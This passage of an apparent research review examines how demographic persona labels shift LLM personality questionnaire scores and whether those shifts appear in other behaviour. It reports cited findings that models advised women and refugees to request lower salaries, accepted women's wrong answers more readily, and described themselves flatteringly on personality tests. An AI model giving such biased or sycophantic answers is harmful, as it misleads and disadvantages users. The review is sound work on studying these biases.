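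The interactions are concentrated in the 12 pairs of a gender identity with a sexual orientation, which make up under 2% of the tests but a third of the flags on scale scores. "Transgender person" interacted with both "queer" and "heterosexual" in all 14 models. Queer transgender personas scored higher on extraversion than predicted from their two labels in all 13 open models, by a median of 0.18 standard deviations, and lower on anxiety in ten of them. Heterosexual transgender personas and queer men tended to differ from their predicted scores in the opposite direction.

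These effects are small. The typical drop in anxiety was 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 21, or 1.3% of the range. Response bias could also produce this drop, because all the anxiety items are keyed the same way, so a slight preference for lower numbers would reduce the score. Response bias is less likely to explain the extraversion result, because that scale is balanced and a uniform change in agreement cancels out.

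A model can show few interactions between labels without making full use of each one. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, had eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, predict how Americans with one, two or three given attributes would answer opinion surveys. In the real survey data, the views of a subgroup such as Black Republicans were close to the sum of the tendencies associated with each attribute. In 75% to 81% of comparisons, however, a model's error for one label alone explained its error for the pair better than the sum of the two errors did. Their calibration for GPT-4o mini put this figure at about 40% if the model added the two labels perfectly and about 84% if it ignored one completely.

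Both findings could be correct, at least in part. Rahul and colleagues always gave six labels, so they measured each label's effect in the presence of five others. Those effects can add up even if each is smaller than it would be alone. Rennard and Xypolopoulos could detect that shrinkage because they compared two-label prompts with one-label prompts. But if the label a model kept varied from pair to pair, the Indian audit should probably have found more interactions than it did, so the difference between opinions and personality ratings may matter too. In either case, a shift measured with "a woman" alone may not predict the effect of "woman" in a detailed persona well.

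### Swapping two labels and nothing else

The audit compares groups of different personas. To check that the labels themselves cause the interactions, Rahul and colleagues also changed only two labels in individual personas, giving four versions of each.

In an invented example, a rich Brahmin (a member of the traditionally highest-ranked, priestly caste group) scores 4.0 for conscientiousness, a rich Dalit 3.8 and a poor Brahmin 3.7. Being Dalit lowers the score by 0.2 and being poor lowers it by 0.3, so the prediction for a poor Dalit is 3.5. If the model gives 3.6, the interaction is +0.1, but the poor Dalit still has the lowest of the four scores, so a positive interaction doesn't mean a favorable rating.

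The table gives medians over the 13 open models. "Size" combines the interaction across the answers into one length, and the trait columns are in standard deviations. The team compares the other rows with the last one, which pairs two small steps between neighboring categories that the team did not expect to interact.

| Labels changed | Size | Models above the yardstick | Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism |
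|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man to transgender person, heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 | +0.47 | +0.29 | −0.25 |
| Man to woman, heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 | +0.09 | +0.05 | −0.04 |
| Brahmin to Dalit, rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 | −0.12 | +0.29 | −0.15 |
| Adult to senior citizen, middle to upper middle class | 0.47 | – | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

The first swap reproduces the audit's main interaction at five times the yardstick. The second changes orientation in the same way but uses "woman" instead of "transgender person", and most of the effect disappears. So not every change of gender interacts this strongly with "queer".

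The swaps revealed an interaction involving caste that was nearly as large as the one for transgender and queer labels. This result is new, since no pair of identities involving caste interacted in more than four of the 13 models in the audit. But the audit had few personas for each combination that included caste. With 31 castes and communities and six classes, an average combination of caste and class has about 54 personas, compared with more than 800 for gender and orientation. The swaps don't depend on how many personas share a combination.

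Its content is less consistent across models. Conscientiousness was significantly above the prediction in nine models and below it in none. On openness, however, Qwen2.5 14B was 0.61 standard deviations above the prediction and Mistral Small 24B was 0.47 below. The conscientiousness scale was not very reliable in the audit, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.70 in only three of the 13 models.

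The comparison is also rather lenient. The audit flagged "senior citizen" with "upper middle class" in three models on the separate items, so the pair has some effect. More importantly, the answer format alone is much less likely to create an interaction when the identities change slightly than when they change from rich Brahmin to poor Dalit. A stricter comparison would use two large identity changes with no plausible connection.

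### Rewording and fresh samples

The researchers wrote two more versions of every prompt and tested them on 3,000 personas in 12 models. They changed the scenes, the question, the answer labels and the general instructions, but kept the identity labels and the answer numbers.

The interactions mostly persisted when the prompt was reworded, but their direction was much less stable. At least two of four key pairs of gender and orientation interacted in ten models with the first rewording and in eight with the second. With the original wording, seven of these 12 models gave queer transgender personas lower anxiety scores than the individual labels predict. Five did with the first rewording, and only one with the second. Rahul and colleagues conclude that a single wording can't support a claim that two identities compound or cancel each other.

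Under the predictions in the previous section, this is evidence against a stable stereotype of queer transgender people as unusually calm. The models do react to that pair of labels in particular, since a general sensitivity to edits wouldn't keep producing interactions in the same few places. But distance doesn't show direction, so an interaction that reverses direction still counts as surviving. The team changed the answer labels along with everything else, so either the scenes or the response format could have weakened the anxiety effect. The published check also covers only anxiety, so it doesn't show whether the more consistent rise in extraversion depends on the wording.

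On individual items, the largest effect of a scene template exceeded the largest effect of an identity label in all 13 models. Because the team assigned scenes at random, this mostly adds noise to comparisons between identities, and adding the scene to the regression left at least 98% of the item-level flags in place. However, that correction removes only the effect a scene has on all personas, not any additional effect it has on a particular group.

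A comparison with 1,000 personas that had no identity attributes gave similar results. In the five models tested, identity labels moved the typical item by 0.31 to 0.76 standard deviations but explained only 10% to 28% of the variation in answers. At a temperature of 0, random sampling can account for little of the remaining variation, so most of it must come from the scenes, the order of the sentences and how these combine with the labels.

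Five models also rated a new sample of 5,000 personas. About half of the pairs flagged in the first sample reached significance again (52% on items and 51% on scale scores). The other half may still be real effects, because a sample half the size detects fewer weak ones. The two transgender pairs reached significance again in all five models on both measures, so the evidence for that cluster is strong. An isolated flag elsewhere is only tentative evidence of an effect.

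### Third-person ratings, contradictions and rounding

The models were instructed to infer from the description alone how the person would respond, and the description contained little besides a setting and six labels. This is close to asking for a stereotype, so the results may not apply to models that answer as the persona.

Assigning attributes independently also produced contradictory personas, such as men described as lesbian, and the team flagged that pair on the items in 11 models. A strong reaction to one pair distorts the predictions for other pairs that share a label with it. For example, when the researchers accounted for queer transgender personas, the interaction for queer men remained significant in only four of the 12 models that had shown it. The label swaps avoid this problem, but they don't avoid overlap in meaning between labels. Many people use "queer" to include transgender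 people, so "transgender" may partly repeat "queer".

Restricting answers to whole numbers can also create interactions. Suppose a model's underlying rating is 2.2, answers switch from 2 to 3 at 2.5, and each of two labels adds 0.2. Either label alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but together they give 2.6, which rounds to 3. The answers show an interaction even though the labels' effects on the underlying rating simply add. In synthetic data rounded this way, about three of the 738 pairs departed detectably from their predictions, and the new test flagged at least one pair in 40% of datasets, or 20% when those pairs were excluded. Three is far fewer than the 55 pairs flagged on real items, and models that treat the answers as ordered categories gave the main transgender interaction the same direction. The researchers did not report results from such models for caste and class, where the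 label changes are large and rounding could account for more of the result.

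## Whether the shifts appear outside the questionnaire

Most of the shifts described so far are changes in questionnaire ratings. A label that lowers a model's extraversion score may have no effect on the letters it writes or the advice it gives. It is fairly obvious what inventory items measure, so a model playing a South Korean adult can recognize a question about talkativeness and give the answer people expect of Koreans. This need not affect its behavior in a task that never mentions talkativeness. Anyone who uses an inventory to predict how a simulated customer will behave assumes that the shift carries over to that behavior.

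### Measuring values without asking about them

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested this assumption for values rather than the Big Five. They used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include power, benevolence and tradition. The usual instrument is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), in which each item briefly describes a person and asks respondents to rate how similar they are to that person from 1 to 6. The team used the 40-item and 21-item versions.

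For the comparison they needed a measure that never asks a model to rate itself. They took 104 real queries from chatbot conversations, Reddit and an advice column, each with five ready-made replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how close each reply was to their own thinking and had filled in the 21-item PVQ. A reply counted as expressing a value if its ratings correlated at 0.30 or more with people's scores on that value. The model's score for a value v is then

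score(v) = average over queries of [average log P(reply | query) over the replies tagged with v]

where P is the probability that the model would write exactly that reply. A model with a relatively high power score favors replies that power-minded people identify with.

The team then assigned eight demographic personas to seven open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. A typical instruction was "You are a female. Please think, behave, and talk accordingly." To remove any uniform tendency to agree, the team subtracted each profile's average across the ten values. They then subtracted the model's profile without a persona and compared the result with how each group in the European Social Survey differed from the average of all 37,398 respondents.

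The table shows the cosine similarity between the models' shifts and the human differences, the same zero-based correlation used above for gender stereotypes. A value of 1 means the same pattern, and −1 means the opposite pattern.

| Persona | PVQ-40 | PVQ-21 | Reply probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | +0.68 | +0.42 | −0.59 |
| Female | +0.06 | +0.13 | +0.62 |
| Aged 20 to 39 | +0.95 | +0.60 | −0.26 |
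| Aged 80 or over | +0.89 | +0.82 | +0.05 |
| Right-wing | +0.70 | +0.69 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | +0.86 | +0.78 | +0.65 |
| Below university | +0.53 | +0.71 | −0.40 |
| University or above | +0.10 | −0.42 | +0.35 |
| Average | +0.60 | +0.47 | −0.03 |

On the questionnaires, the personas mostly shifted in the same direction as the human groups, especially for age and politics. On the 40-item version, 62 of the 80 shifts matched the human direction. With reply probabilities, 40 of 80 did, the number expected by chance.

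Cosine similarity measures only the direction of the shifts, and the questionnaire shifts were far larger than the differences in the human survey. The right-wing persona raised the power score by 2.13 points, whereas right-leaning Europeans scored 0.06 points above the survey average. Part of that gap arises because the survey counted anyone right of center, while "right-wing" suggests someone more committed. Still, the persona seems to exaggerate how right-wing people differ from the average. The study also had no stereotype ratings, so the match in direction doesn't show where the shifts came from.

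### The same shift for every persona

The last column of the table has opposite signs for men and women and for left and right. Song and colleagues describe the shifts as directionally incoherent, but their detailed results suggest a simpler explanation, that every persona moved the reply probabilities in much the same direction. The next table gives the cosine between the shifts of two opposing groups, calculated from the published values.

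| Opposing groups | People | PVQ-40 | Reply probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female | −0.99 | +0.11 | +0.93 |
| Aged 20 to 39 and 80 or over | −0.97 | −0.83 | +0.86 |
| Right-wing and left-wing | −0.86 | −0.84 | +0.92 |
| Below university and university | −1.00 | +0.14 | +0.89 |

Under all eight personas, replies expressing benevolence, universalism and self-direction became relatively more probable, and those expressing achievement, power, stimulation and tradition became relatively less probable. Traditional replies became less probable even for the persona aged 80 or over, which scored 1.46 points higher on tradition in the questionnaire. Real men and women differ from the average in opposite directions, so a shift shared by both personas can match only one of the two groups. The changes of sign in the first table therefore come from the human data, not from models reacting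 erratically to each label.

Comparing each persona with the no-persona profile doesn't remove this shared shift. Subtracting the male persona's shifts from the female persona's would, but the team rescaled each set of probability shifts to the same length before publishing them, so readers can't recover that difference from the figures.

The shared shift may also have little to do with values. It resembles the models' average profile without a persona, with a cosine of about 0.8, so the values whose replies were already the most probable gained the most. That would happen if a persona instruction made all the ready-made replies less probable by a similar proportion. The log-probability of a reply is a sum over its words, so long replies would lose more than short ones, and values with longer replies would appear to fall. Averaging the log-probability per word would show how much of the shift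 comes from this effect.

The tags are also noisy. With about 46 ratings per reply, a correlation of at least 0.30 would occur by chance in roughly 2% of the 5,200 pairings of a reply with a value, or about 110 pairings, and the dataset has only 286 value tags. The tags carry some information, because people's questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they would identify with, even among participants whose data had not been used for tagging. But tags this noisy could easily fail to reveal a small effect of gender or education.

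The experiment shows that the large, opposite questionnaire shifts for age and politics had no visible counterpart in the reply probabilities. It is much weaker evidence that the labels had no effect on those probabilities at all.

The result probably applies in part to the Big Five. Models recognize what Big Five items measure even more easily than what value items measure, so they can infer the expected answer from a persona label at least as easily. The effects may be smaller, however, because age and politics are closely tied to values such as tradition, whereas nationality and gender shifted most Big Five scores by only a few percent of the scale. The replies already have Big Five tags, so a researcher could run the same personas and compare the results with trait differences measured in another survey.

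### How items give away the trait

Song and colleagues attribute the gap to the wording of the items. They showed seven models an item and the definition of a value or trait, and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both misses and false alarms. The average F1 was 0.83 for the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 0.69 for the 40-item PVQ, but 0.09 for the queries and replies, which is close to guessing.

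The team then rewrote the items to hide the trait. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". An item's trait explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers to the Big Five Inventory before the rewrite and 24% after it, compared with about 9% if the items had been sorted at random. This share fell in all eight models tested. For the PVQ, it fell from 53% to 43%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

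So at least part of the consistency in Big Five answers depends on obvious wording. But the rewritten items also describe more specific habits, and a person can be talkative without outlasting everyone else in a conversation. People might answer such items less consistently too.

Instruction training seems to strengthen models' reaction to cues. In four pairs of models, each a raw text predictor and its instruction-trained version, the value explained 42% of the variation on the original PVQ items before that training and 61% after it. On the rewritten items, the share stayed at about 45%. The sample is small and the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), but this is what one would expect if the training taught models to give a fitting answer when a question's topic is clear. The Big Five Inventory showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

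None of these tests with rewritten items used a persona. The obvious next step would be to run the eight personas on the rewritten questionnaire, which would keep the rating scale and remove only the cues. If the age and politics shifts then shrank sharply, the wording would be causing them too.

Questionnaire wording can also appear in generated text. Amidei and colleagues had models write persona descriptions from Eysenck answers, then retested the personas, and the scores were largely as intended. But the descriptions closely mirrored some of the questionnaire's items, so the retest partly measured repeated wording. Text that a model writes after seeing an inventory is therefore poor evidence that the trait exists outside the inventory.

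### Essays, status updates and chats

Studies of free text find associations between persona labels and traits. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters personas defined by mood, occupation, personality or politics. For each persona, the models answered surveys, wrote an 800-word personal story and 20 Facebook updates, and answered questions about work, family and music in short chats. GPT-4o judged which characteristics each text expressed.

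In Qwen 2.5 32B, which the team considers representative, the pilot, nurse, actor, sales assistant and chief executive all seemed extraverted, while the economist was more introverted. Right-wing and authoritarian personas seemed less agreeable than left-wing and libertarian ones. Nobody had specified these traits, so they came from the models or the judge.

Using GPT-4o as the judge seriously complicates interpreting the results. If a story mentions economic forecasts, GPT-4o may label its narrator introverted because it associates economists with introversion. Its labels agreed reasonably well with human ones (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement), but human readers can hold the same stereotype. Removing every mention of the occupation before judging would help. The trait results also average over all the tasks, including the surveys, so they don't show how introverted the economist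 was in the stories alone.

The comparison between tasks is more informative. Reusens and colleagues measured consistency with entropy, which is 0 if every response expresses the same characteristic and 1 if responses split evenly. Responses were most consistent in surveys, stories and status updates, and least consistent in chats. In chats, characteristics assigned by the prompt were not significantly more consistent than those left open. One reason is that a question about favorite music gives a persona little chance to express its politics. But consistency doesn't establish a shift, because a model that makes every persona agreeable is perfectly consistent and shows no difference between groups.

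The situation set up in a prompt can affect the personality a model expresses more than an explicitly assigned trait does. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, GPT-5.2 held 1,080 ten-turn dialogues in English. The prompts named one high trait or none, gave the model the role of a chat partner, salesperson or customer, and asked for an emotional style, a rational style or neither. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the traits expressed in the dialogues. The table shows the estimated share of variation in each trait's ratings that was due to naming that trait, to the role and to the style.

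| Trait | Naming the trait | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

Asking the model for a rational style changed how conscientious it seemed more than asking for conscientiousness did. When the prompt named no trait, the model seemed more conscientious and less open as a salesperson or customer than as a chat partner. In the dialogue study, the salesperson role also reduced the differences between personalities, except when the prompt asked for neuroticism.

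If casting a model as a salesperson can suppress the effect of an explicit instruction to be open-minded, it could easily hide the weaker effect of a nationality. However, the percentages depend on the options the researchers chose, and two similar roles would have produced a smaller share. The results do suggest looking for identity effects first in open conversation, where there are fewer instructions that could mask the label's effect.

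A persona label can also change a text's wording and little else. In *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) had six open models write short texts about people such as a German who is always on time. The models wrote as a plain assistant or as one of 11 personas, including a socialist and a baby boomer. Word choice differed somewhat under the personas, but the texts were about as generic as the assistant's. The researchers treat generic language as a sign of stereotyping. They measured it with dictionary scores for how concrete and specific the words are, which would not detect a difference in opinion expressed in equally general language.

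### Exam answers and salary advice

Decisions are a harder test than style because the output is a choice or a number. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on models including Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B.

In the first, the models took on a sex, an ethnicity or a migrant status and answered 1,800 multiple-choice exam questions. Only 5 of 720 comparisons between personas were significant at the usual 5% level, and only 2 remained so after correction for the number of tests. Chance alone can produce up to about 36 at that level. The number was probably so low because the models gave nearly identical answers under every persona, and the test counts only the questions on which two personas differ.

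In the second experiment, the label described the user, who asked whether an answer was correct. Wherever the model's acceptance rates for men and women differed significantly, it accepted women's answers more often, even when those answers were wrong. A stereotype of women as less knowledgeable would predict the reverse. The researchers suggest that training may have made models more agreeable toward groups that are often targets of bias.

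In the third experiment, the team asked the model what salary a user should request for a specialist job in Denver. Of 400 comparisons between labels, 111 (28%) were significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. In many of these cases the model advised women to ask for substantially less than men, and refugees mostly received lower figures than expatriates. The team then combined the labels with the highest averages into a "male Asian expatriate" and those with the lowest into a "female Hispanic refugee". The expatriate got significantly higher figures in 35 of 40 tests.

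The exam and salary experiments differ in two ways, so their results don't establish that labels affect advice about money but not answers to knowledge questions. The exam label described the model, while the salary label described the user. Exam questions also have right answers, which leaves a capable model little room to vary, while an opening salary request has no right answer. The salary results come from 30 runs of a single wording, so they might not hold if the prompt were reworded. Some labels also carry relevant information, since a refugee may have less local work experience than an expatriate, but nothing in the prompt gave a reason to advise a woman to ask for less than a man.

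Other research on persona effects is mixed. Taday Morocho and colleagues cite work by Banayeeanzade and colleagues that found large, systematic differences between demographic personas on reasoning tests, so the near-identical exam scores may not hold for every model or test. They also cite Hu and Collier, who found that persona variables explain little of the variation in people's subjective labels for texts. De Duro and colleagues summarize earlier research in which persona variables explain a sizeable share of the variation in surveys.

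### Test-taking or relevance

The questionnaire shift may be only test-taking, where the model infers what an item measures and answers as the group is expected to. Alternatively, the model may have learned stereotypes that affect any task in which the label seems relevant. The label is highly relevant to a personality questionnaire, somewhat relevant to a salary negotiation, and irrelevant to a physics question. Exam scores should stay flat under either explanation, so that result doesn't show which one is correct.

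The reply probabilities and the rewritten items favor the test-taking explanation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) also supports it. The study compared the self-reports of 11 models with their behavior in tasks on risk, honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias. Persona prompts made the self-reports more consistent from one conversation to the next but didn't make the models' behavior match them. Those personas were psychological descriptions rather than demographic labels, so the result is only indirect evidence about identity.

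The salary advice suggests that the shifts matter outside the questionnaire. So do the replies to people in distress that Goel and colleagues collected, in which models blamed an immigrant's identity for problems the post had not linked to it. Neither case involved a questionnaire, so test-taking can't fully explain how models react to identity labels. It could still fully explain the personality scores, because neither study measured a trait. For example, a model might advise women to ask for less money but write no more anxiously when it plays a woman.

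On balance, relevance explains more of the evidence, but it doesn't justify predicting behavior from questionnaire scores, because it implies that a persona label's effect depends on the task. No study has yet shown the same Big Five shift in both questionnaire answers and text from the same personas.

An experiment could test whether the shifts appear outside the questionnaire by measuring one trait across several tasks. One suitable trait is extraversion, on which GPT-4's South Korean personas scored clearly lower than its American ones. A model playing each nationality could fill in the original inventory and a version with disguised items, then describe its plans for a free Saturday. Researchers would remove place names, foods and other clues to nationality from the plans, and judges would then rate how outgoing the plans were. The experiment should compare the two personas under several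 templates and include a control persona, such as "an adult who lives near a river".

If the gap appeared only with the original items, test-taking would be the better explanation. If it also appeared in the Saturday plans but not in a task such as correcting a spreadsheet, the better explanation would be that nationality is more relevant to some tasks than others. A larger version with 20 or 30 nationalities could show whether those with the biggest questionnaire shifts also have the biggest shifts in text. Anyone using the inventory to predict a model's text needs to know this.

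The salary study needs a smaller change. It should apply the same gender label to the user in one condition and to the model in the other, where the model would name its own opening salary figure as a woman or a man. If the gap appeared in both conditions, the stereotype would not depend on whose identity the prompt described. If it appeared only for users, it would reflect how models treat people, and the persona results would need a separate explanation.

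## What this means for measuring a model's own personality

Many studies test a model without a persona and present the resulting personality score as the model's own. Such a score is also often the baseline for measuring persona shifts. It is open to the same doubts about wording, response bias and behavior as a persona's score. A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as the model's own answer.

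### The assistant is a persona too

To get a rating from a model, a researcher has to supply an item, a scale and usually an instruction, each of which can be worded in many ways. Deleting a persona line such as "You are a woman" leaves the rest of this text in the prompt.

Researchers don't agree on what the rest of the prompt should say. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used a minimal standing instruction about answer format. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, used the instruction "Assume you are an LLM agent with a distinct personality". Neither prompt names a social group, so either could be treated as the no-persona condition, but the second explicitly asks for a personality.

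Training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant also gives the model a character. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after this kind of training and found that it systematically shifted Big Five scores toward socially desirable traits. *LLMs and Personalities* gave two personality questionnaires to models of different sizes and treated the assistant as one persona among several. Larger models answered more consistently under most personas, and this pattern was most predictable for the assistant.

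A no-persona score is therefore the assistant's score under one particular wording. Testing a model without assistant training wouldn't give a neutral score either, because only the prompt would indicate who is filling in the questionnaire, and that could be anyone. Every score depends on a prompt, so researchers have to choose a baseline and report it.

The choice of baseline changes every persona shift measured against it. The difference between the scores for "a woman" and "a man" does not depend on the baseline, which is a good reason to prefer that measure.

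### What a reported profile licenses

A November 2026 study in *Scientific Reports* is a typical example of a reported personality profile. According to Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff asked 70 people and seven models, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3, to describe themselves in German. Each model answered ten times. The models' profiles were fairly stable, with higher self-ratings than the people's for conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability.

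*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports a similar profile in a language other than German, for three OpenAI models on the 44-item Big Five Inventory. The table gives averages on a scale from 1 to 5, with standard deviations in brackets. The standard deviations measure variation across 20 repeated runs for the models and across individuals for people.

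| Respondent | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.98 (0.66) | 3.55 (0.73) | 3.18 (0.90) | 3.66 (0.72) | 3.04 (0.88) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.58 (0.12) | 4.06 (0.12) | 3.78 (0.11) | 4.24 (0.13) | 1.96 (0.20) |
| GPT-4o | 4.68 (0.25) | 4.12 (0.32) | 3.15 (0.28) | 4.27 (0.32) | 1.98 (0.39) |
| GPT-5 | 4.69 (0.17) | 4.69 (0.16) | 3.10 (0.37) | 4.27 (0.18) | 2.11 (0.21) |

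Assistants of this period usually seem to describe themselves flatteringly when asked, but we can be much less confident that they are conscientious, agreeable and calm. All three differences in the Mainz study are in the desirable direction, and Salecha and colleagues found that models shift their answers that way when a prompt looks like a personality test. The shift was stronger in larger and more recent models, according to PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards*.

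The stability also needs qualifying, because asking a model the same questions ten times tests whether its answers are repeatable, but not whether they would stay the same if the questions were reworded. The 70 sets of model answers come from only seven models, so they provide much less information about models in general than answers from 70 people do about people.

The Mainz team also asked participants open-ended questions about their interests, hopes and reactions to stress. Ten human raters tended to score the models' answers higher than the people's on every trait examined, especially emotional stability. Response bias on a rating scale can't explain that difference, but the answers were still self-descriptions. The raters could also tell human from AI texts with 83% accuracy, so their expectations about machines may have influenced the scores.

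Giving a model a different role can change its personality scores. In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo answer a ten-item questionnaire as an Italian university student. It scored higher than 111 real students on agreeableness, extraversion and openness, but lower on conscientiousness, the reverse of the Mainz result for that trait. The two studies used different models, questionnaires and human samples, so the role may not be the only cause. Still, the claim that models are more conscientious than people seems to apply to the assistant, not to every role a model can play.

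### Whether the inventory suits models at all

Zierahn and colleagues ran the largest test of this, on 244 models from 49 families. They first assessed whether the items in five Big Five inventories were appropriate descriptions of a language model, and found that the original items were not. For example, it is hard to see what "I leave my belongings around" could mean for a program. Items adapted for language models reached an acceptable standard, so this part of the problem can be fixed.

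They then gave the best inventory to all the models. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores, so the standard deviation between models was about 17% of the overall standard deviation. *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) found statistically significant differences between six models on four of the five traits. The two results are compatible because a statistically significant difference can be tiny.

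Researchers can still tell models apart when stable differences between them account for only 3% of the variation in scores. If the other 97% were independent variation that averages out, the mean of 130 scores per model would have a reliability of 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variation in those means would reflect stable differences between models. But if much of the variation comes from wording, researchers have to average over wordings as well as runs. Averaging also makes a small difference easier to detect, but no larger. It doesn't remove response bias either, which accounted for most of the variation between the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested.

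The models' scores did not show the five-factor structure found in humans. Four of the five traits correlated with one another at 0.92 or more across models, so each pair shared at least about 85% of its variance. In effect, the four scales measured the same thing. Sühr and colleagues had also failed to recover the five human factors from older models.

Carpi and De Vincenzo compared the ten correlations between pairs of traits in a single model's answers with those in the student sample. The match was 0.37 when every prompt described the same generic student. When prompts added an age, a gender, a field of study and other details, the answers varied more but the match fell to 0.08. With only ten correlations in each comparison, both figures are imprecise. The researchers suggest that such details may cue demographic stereotypes for each trait separately, without the links between traits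 found in real people.

In an earlier position paper, *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) go further. They list six defining features of personality, including stability over time, consistency across situations and relevance to behavior, and conclude that language models fully meet none of them. The reasons differ by feature. The evidence against consistency across situations is strong, but the paper finds too little evidence to decide whether models are stable over time.

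### The case for using the scores anyway

Other researchers think the inventories can be made to work. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes a test by Serapio-García and colleagues, tried on 18 models, as the first scientifically validated personality test for chatbots. In that work, personality prompts also influenced the social media posts that models wrote, so the scores had some connection to other output.

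Scores can also be very repeatable under fixed conditions. Conscientiousness, for example, rose from 4.12 in GPT-4o to 4.69 in GPT-5. With 20 runs per model, the standard error of that difference is about 0.08, so chance variation between runs can't explain it. A developer who gives every new version the same questionnaire could use such a jump as a warning that the assistant presents itself differently. Using the same prompt each time removes any wording effect that the versions share, just as a shared template does for two personas. But the new version may react differently to that particular prompt, and a change in settings between versions could also affect the score.

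This is a reasonable use, and it doesn't require claiming that the model has a personality in the human sense. Even Zierahn's team allows in its position paper that the tests might provide a standard vocabulary for how models come across to users.

Reliable personality scores don't necessarily predict a model's behavior. When Kocielnik and colleagues gave models psychological personas, the Big Five scales were as internally consistent as they are in people, with average alphas between 0.79 and 0.86. Yet the scores correlated with behavior at only about 0.06 to 0.07, explaining less than 0.5% of the variance. Because the scales were reliable, noisy measurement can't be the reason. In Gates Cambridge's *'Personality test' shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Serapio-García similarly warns that a chatbot may report being very agreeable and then act aggressively in real tasks with the same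 prompts.

### Locating the neutral prompt inside the model

Ma, Zhang and Weng tried to reduce the effect of wording by using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Their method, Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI), works as follows for extraversion:

1. Instruct the model to answer open-ended questions as a very outgoing person, then as a very withdrawn one. A second model scores the answers from 0 to 100, giving two average scores, s₊ and s₋.
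2. Record the average activations under both instructions, h₊ and h₋, and under a neutral instruction, h₀.
3. Treat the line from h₋ to h₊ as the extraversion scale, and find how far along it the neutral activations lie.
4. Take the score at the same relative position between s₋ and s₊.

In symbols, the position and the score are

c = (h₀ − h₋) · (h₊ − h₋) / |h₊ − h₋|²

score = s₋ + c(s₊ − s₋)

with c limited to values between 0 and 1. If the withdrawn answers average 10, the outgoing ones average 90, and the neutral activations lie 40% of the way along the line, the score is 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42.

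The team compared PVNI with two inventories and with direct scoring of open-ended answers, using ten sets of prompts for each method. PVNI scores varied least across prompt sets for every trait in all three models. The table shows scores for extraversion, the least stable trait in most of the comparisons, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the standard deviation across prompt sets in brackets.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
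|---|---|---|---|
| 50-item inventory | 47.5 (10.5) | 57.5 (9.8) | 75.0 (11.2) |
| 120-item inventory | 66.7 (12.8) | 74.0 (7.1) | 70.8 (14.9) |
| Scored open-ended answers | 58.8 (15.3) | 39.3 (4.4) | 37.0 (24.9) |
| PVNI | 42.9 (2.5) | 51.0 (1.3) | 60.2 (5.9) |

Which model scores as the most extraverted depends on the method. Qwen ranks last for extraversion on both inventories and on PVNI, but first when a judge scores its open-ended answers. A small spread doesn't show which method is right, because a method that gave every model a 50 would have no spread.

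The spreads aren't quite comparable either. For the inventories, the team reworded the items or added a line about having a personality. For PVNI, it replaced the open-ended questions or reworded the two extreme instructions, but apparently left the neutral instruction unchanged. The neutral instruction defines the model's default, so its wording matters most here. Running PVNI with ten different neutral prompts would be a much better test of whether it avoids the problem.

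Ma and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The second model's preferences affect s₊ and s₋, and the neutral activations may be far from the line between the extremes. The method also needs access to a model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial systems.

### Replacing the description with a trained trait vector

*Beyond Persona Prompting*, from November 2026, represents each simulated person by five numbers, one per trait, instead of a verbal description. It trains a small add-on that feeds those numbers into an otherwise unchanged model. The training uses 15,775 people's answers to 30 items of the 50-item IPIP questionnaire, and the test uses the other 20 items.

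The outcome measure was Tucker's congruence, which compares how strongly each item reflects each trait in the simulated and the human answers. A value of 0.95 or more counts as equality, and 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 0.28 without any trait information, 0.46 to 0.50 with the traits described in the prompt, and about 0.85 with the trained add-on. Two random halves of the human sample scored 0.99 when compared with each other. On a different inventory, the model scored about 0.80 with the add-on and 0.61 to 0.63 with descriptions.

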